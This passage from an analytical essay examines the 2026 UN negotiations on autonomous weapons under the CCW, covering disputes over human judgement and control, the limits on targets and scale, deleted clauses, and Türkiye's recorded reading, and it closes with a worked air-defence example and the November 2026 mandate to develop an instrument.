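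Israel had a more straightforward reason: it thought that treating "human judgement and control" as a single concept encouraged people to infer a duty of continuing control over the weapon. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. Israel even opposed a clause under which people would determine that the use of a weapon complies with IHL, because this might require a new determination for each use. Its concern about continuing control was reasonable, but, as Norway pointed out, the draft report already explained that the old phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct control.

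Norway was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the text preserved the human role. After days of pressure from Norway and Ireland, the parties added a sentence on human judgement. As quoted by OhmyNews, it states that people, regardless of how they exercise control, "need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with IHL and need to implement those measures "in practice".

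This largely answers Egypt. A built-in constraint can be one of the necessary measures, but a person must decide whether it is sufficient. An army's regulations might, for example, let any drone with a built-in rule protecting hospitals attack in any city. The rule is a form of control, but nobody has judged whether it is enough in a city where hospitals have moved into schools. A commander who considers this may conclude that the drone needs a new map every hour, and she must then make sure it gets one.

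The adopted sentence is weaker on what happens after launch. Norway and Ireland had wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgements while the weapon operates, and Norway wanted this to include cases where changing circumstances call for a new judgement. Pakistan pointed out that a commander may prepare an attack carefully and still have no means of affecting what the weapon does next. Under the adopted sentence, the commander needs a radio link and a stop button if she judges them necessary for compliance, so a government that thinks limits set beforehand are enough can accept it and provide neither.

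On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking the parties to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgement". They did not, but Human Rights Watch later described the report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. That description is fair if the phrase is read with the added sentence, though generous if it is read alone.

### Limits on targets, time, area and scale

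The December draft lists these measures for exercising judgement and control:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Do not let the weapon significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the attack.
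- Make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because the clause on deactivation uses "and/or", a drone that shuts itself down after 20 minutes would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the drone sooner. Even the draft that campaigners preferred to the final report did not require that a person be able to intervene.

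During the last session, the chair's text dropped the number of engagements from the list of limits. The ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked for its return. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered it, but thought that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks was unusually practical guidance. Norway was right, because such a limit reduces the harm from errors that nobody has noticed. Suppose 40 drones, each able to attack once, receive a faulty map and an hour to search a district. The limits on time and area still allow 40 attacks on the wrong buildings. If somebody has to review the results after every five attacks, they may notice the error before the drones hit a sixth building.

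The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as warships, because the status of these targets rarely changes before the weapon strikes. Constraints are easier to write for such targets, but the restriction would rule out many attacks that IHL now permits, which helps explain why the ICRC has not yet obtained it.

Governments disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary. It pointed out that some clauses require only that a user be able to limit or stop the weapon, not that the user do so each time. Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's opening line because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. An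 engineer therefore cannot tell from that line whether a drone must have a stop button.

### What the negotiators removed

The December draft would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch deleted this clause because governments could not agree whether it should say "must" or "should", according to OhmyNews. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil formally expressed regret. The final report still restricts weapons that cannot comply with IHL but no longer addresses their manufacture in this way.

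Human Rights Watch adds that the final version removed references to design and development. This may be the most important deletion for built-in constraints, because engineers write those constraints long before a commander plans an attack. The elements still cover some of what happens before use. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting for the conference that the elements contain measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and require that people can understand its use and expected effects.

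The negotiators also removed references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. None of these words appears in the December draft, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September 2026, so governments must have added the words during the year and then removed them. Without traceability, investigators can still question the people who launched a weapon, so OhmyNews goes too far in concluding that nobody can be held responsible. But if a drone hits a hospital and keeps no record of its position or its map, investigators may never learn whether the enemy deceived its navigation or the hospital was missing from the map, and different people would be at fault in each case.

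Accounts differ slightly on how the text's reference to applicable law changed. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to IHL, whereas the draft referred to international law in general. The summary by In den Bosch mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles an American proposal. Norway had interpreted that proposal as including human rights law where it applies in war, while Israel wanted the text to refer only to IHL.

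Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Governments that wanted a stronger text presumably accepted the weaker one because the alternative was no report.

### Responsibility and Türkiye's recorded reading

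The December draft repeats the 2019 rule that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. It adds that states "must" ensure individual accountability in accordance with their IHL obligations and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. States "should" also give users understandable controls, instructions, and training that covers what the weapon cannot do, and take measures against automation bias.

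The draft would also have helped with the faulty update that made 200 drones overlook hospitals in the next map square. It calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This would probably include the faster map search, which the GGE's 2018 wording did not cover.

According to In den Bosch's summary, the adopted elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, but governments disagree about what the elements commit them to. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the elements to create no new legal obligations, and each "must" to apply to a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to the first Additional Protocol, which contains much of the detailed law on precautions and weapons reviews, and it does not accept that the elements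 show this law to be customary.

Türkiye also reads "control and human judgement" as adding no standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It said that paragraph 36D, on changes to the mission, does not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within parameters that a person authorised beforehand. It added that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

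One state's statement does not bind the others, and some of this is uncontroversial. Norway and the ICRC also reject the idea that IHL always requires direct control. But the consensus included both Ireland, which told the session that IHL was a floor and not a ceiling, and Türkiye, which opposes using the GGE's work as the basis for a binding treaty. A court or military lawyer interpreting the text will find support in the record for both a demanding reading and a very modest one.

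### An air-defence battery with no time for a veto

Singapore opposed the Irish and Norwegian wording on keeping the capacity to act, citing air defence. Its delegate said that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when missiles arrive within seconds, and that constant human control would contradict the notion of autonomy. The ICRC said in the same debate that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Norway said the wording did not mean constant control, only that when the law requires a judgement, someone must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that time.

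In an example with invented figures, a battery defends a city against a ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second. Radar detects the missile 45 kilometres away, 30 seconds before impact. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 15 kilometres from the city. The missile reaches that point 20 seconds after detection and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, so the battery must fire within 5 seconds of detection. If the computer takes 3 seconds to confirm the track, a supervisor has 2 seconds to veto the launch, which is enough time to press a button but not to check anything.

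The battery's engineers have therefore built in two constraints. The battery may fire only at objects travelling faster than 1,000 metres per second and falling towards the city, and never at anything that answers its identification signal. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, so the speed rule excludes it.

The battery probably meets the definition in paragraph 25. On the chair's reading, a weapon's purpose is irrelevant, and the Patriot accidents showed that a battery built to stop missiles can kill aircrew. A government might still argue that shooting down a missile does not result in loss of life.

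The commander can judge whether the constraints suit the conditions before she switches the battery to automatic, though nobody can judge each launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object, not to its category. Ballistic missiles are always military, but a given radar track might be something else. The battery's computer has to do this checking, so the commander needs to know how often it reports missiles that do not exist and what else is flying nearby. If she concludes that the battery needs closed airspace and a telephone line to air traffic control, the new sentence in the elements requires someone to arrange both.

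She can also intervene after activation, because the automatic mode may stay on for hours. Suppose air traffic control reports that an airliner has strayed into the area where the interceptors meet their targets. The battery would not aim at the airliner, but an interceptor could still lock on to it, as one apparently did to Lieutenant White's jet in 2003. The commander could suspend firing for three minutes while the airliner leaves. If missiles arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes, the chance that at least one arrives during the pause is

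1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

She may decide that this risk to the city is too high. She has time to make that decision, and it cannot be left to the battery's constraints. Singapore's argument applies to the two seconds before a launch, not to the hours around it, so an army could not reasonably use it to justify having no telephone line.

The constraints are less useful against cruise missiles, because many fly about as fast as an airliner. The speed rule would stop the battery from shooting at them, and a limit low enough to include them would include airliners too. But a cruise missile that appears 40 kilometres away and flies at 240 metres per second takes 167 seconds to arrive. If the interceptor must meet it 10 kilometres out, a supervisor has 115 seconds before the battery must fire to ask whether any airliner is missing. The army could let the battery fire automatically at fast objects and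 require approval for slow ones. This arrangement would fail if 30 cruise missiles arrived together, because one supervisor would have less than four seconds for each.

The army might therefore want the software to lower the speed limit by itself when it detects a large attack. The December draft would have forbidden a weapon to significantly modify its parameters without human intervention, while Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL. Under Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36D, the change might be acceptable if the commander had already authorised any limit between 200 and 1,000 metres per second. But she would then have in effect authorised the battery to fire at objects as slow as airliners, whatever the limit is when she switches it on. She should approve such a range only if she would be willing to approve its lowest value.

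If the battery then shoots down an airliner, the lack of time for a veto would explain why the supervisor did not stop it, but would not excuse whoever let the software lower the limit or left the airspace open.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, the CCW's main meeting in November, endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority.

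At the preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another round of discussion would not solve any of the outstanding problems. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. It also expected these weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, and the United Kingdom wanted one that built on the elements and preserved the consensus.

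The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to produce an instrument within two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" the instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

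The instrument's legal form has not been decided. Under the mandate, the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

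The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Before the September session, ICRC (2026) had urged the parties to keep the draft elements as a baseline, especially the definition. ICRC (2026) also proposes a treaty that goes further than those elements. It should ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under those rules, an autonomous drone could not lawfully target enemy infantry, even if it recognised civilians and surrendering soldiers without error.

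The choice between "develop" and "negotiate" may matter little during the talks, where diplomats will argue over the same sentences either way. It matters more for the outcome, because the parties have not committed themselves to a treaty and any of them can block one. If a party does so in 2028, the majority could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger rules, but without the signatures of the United States and Russia.
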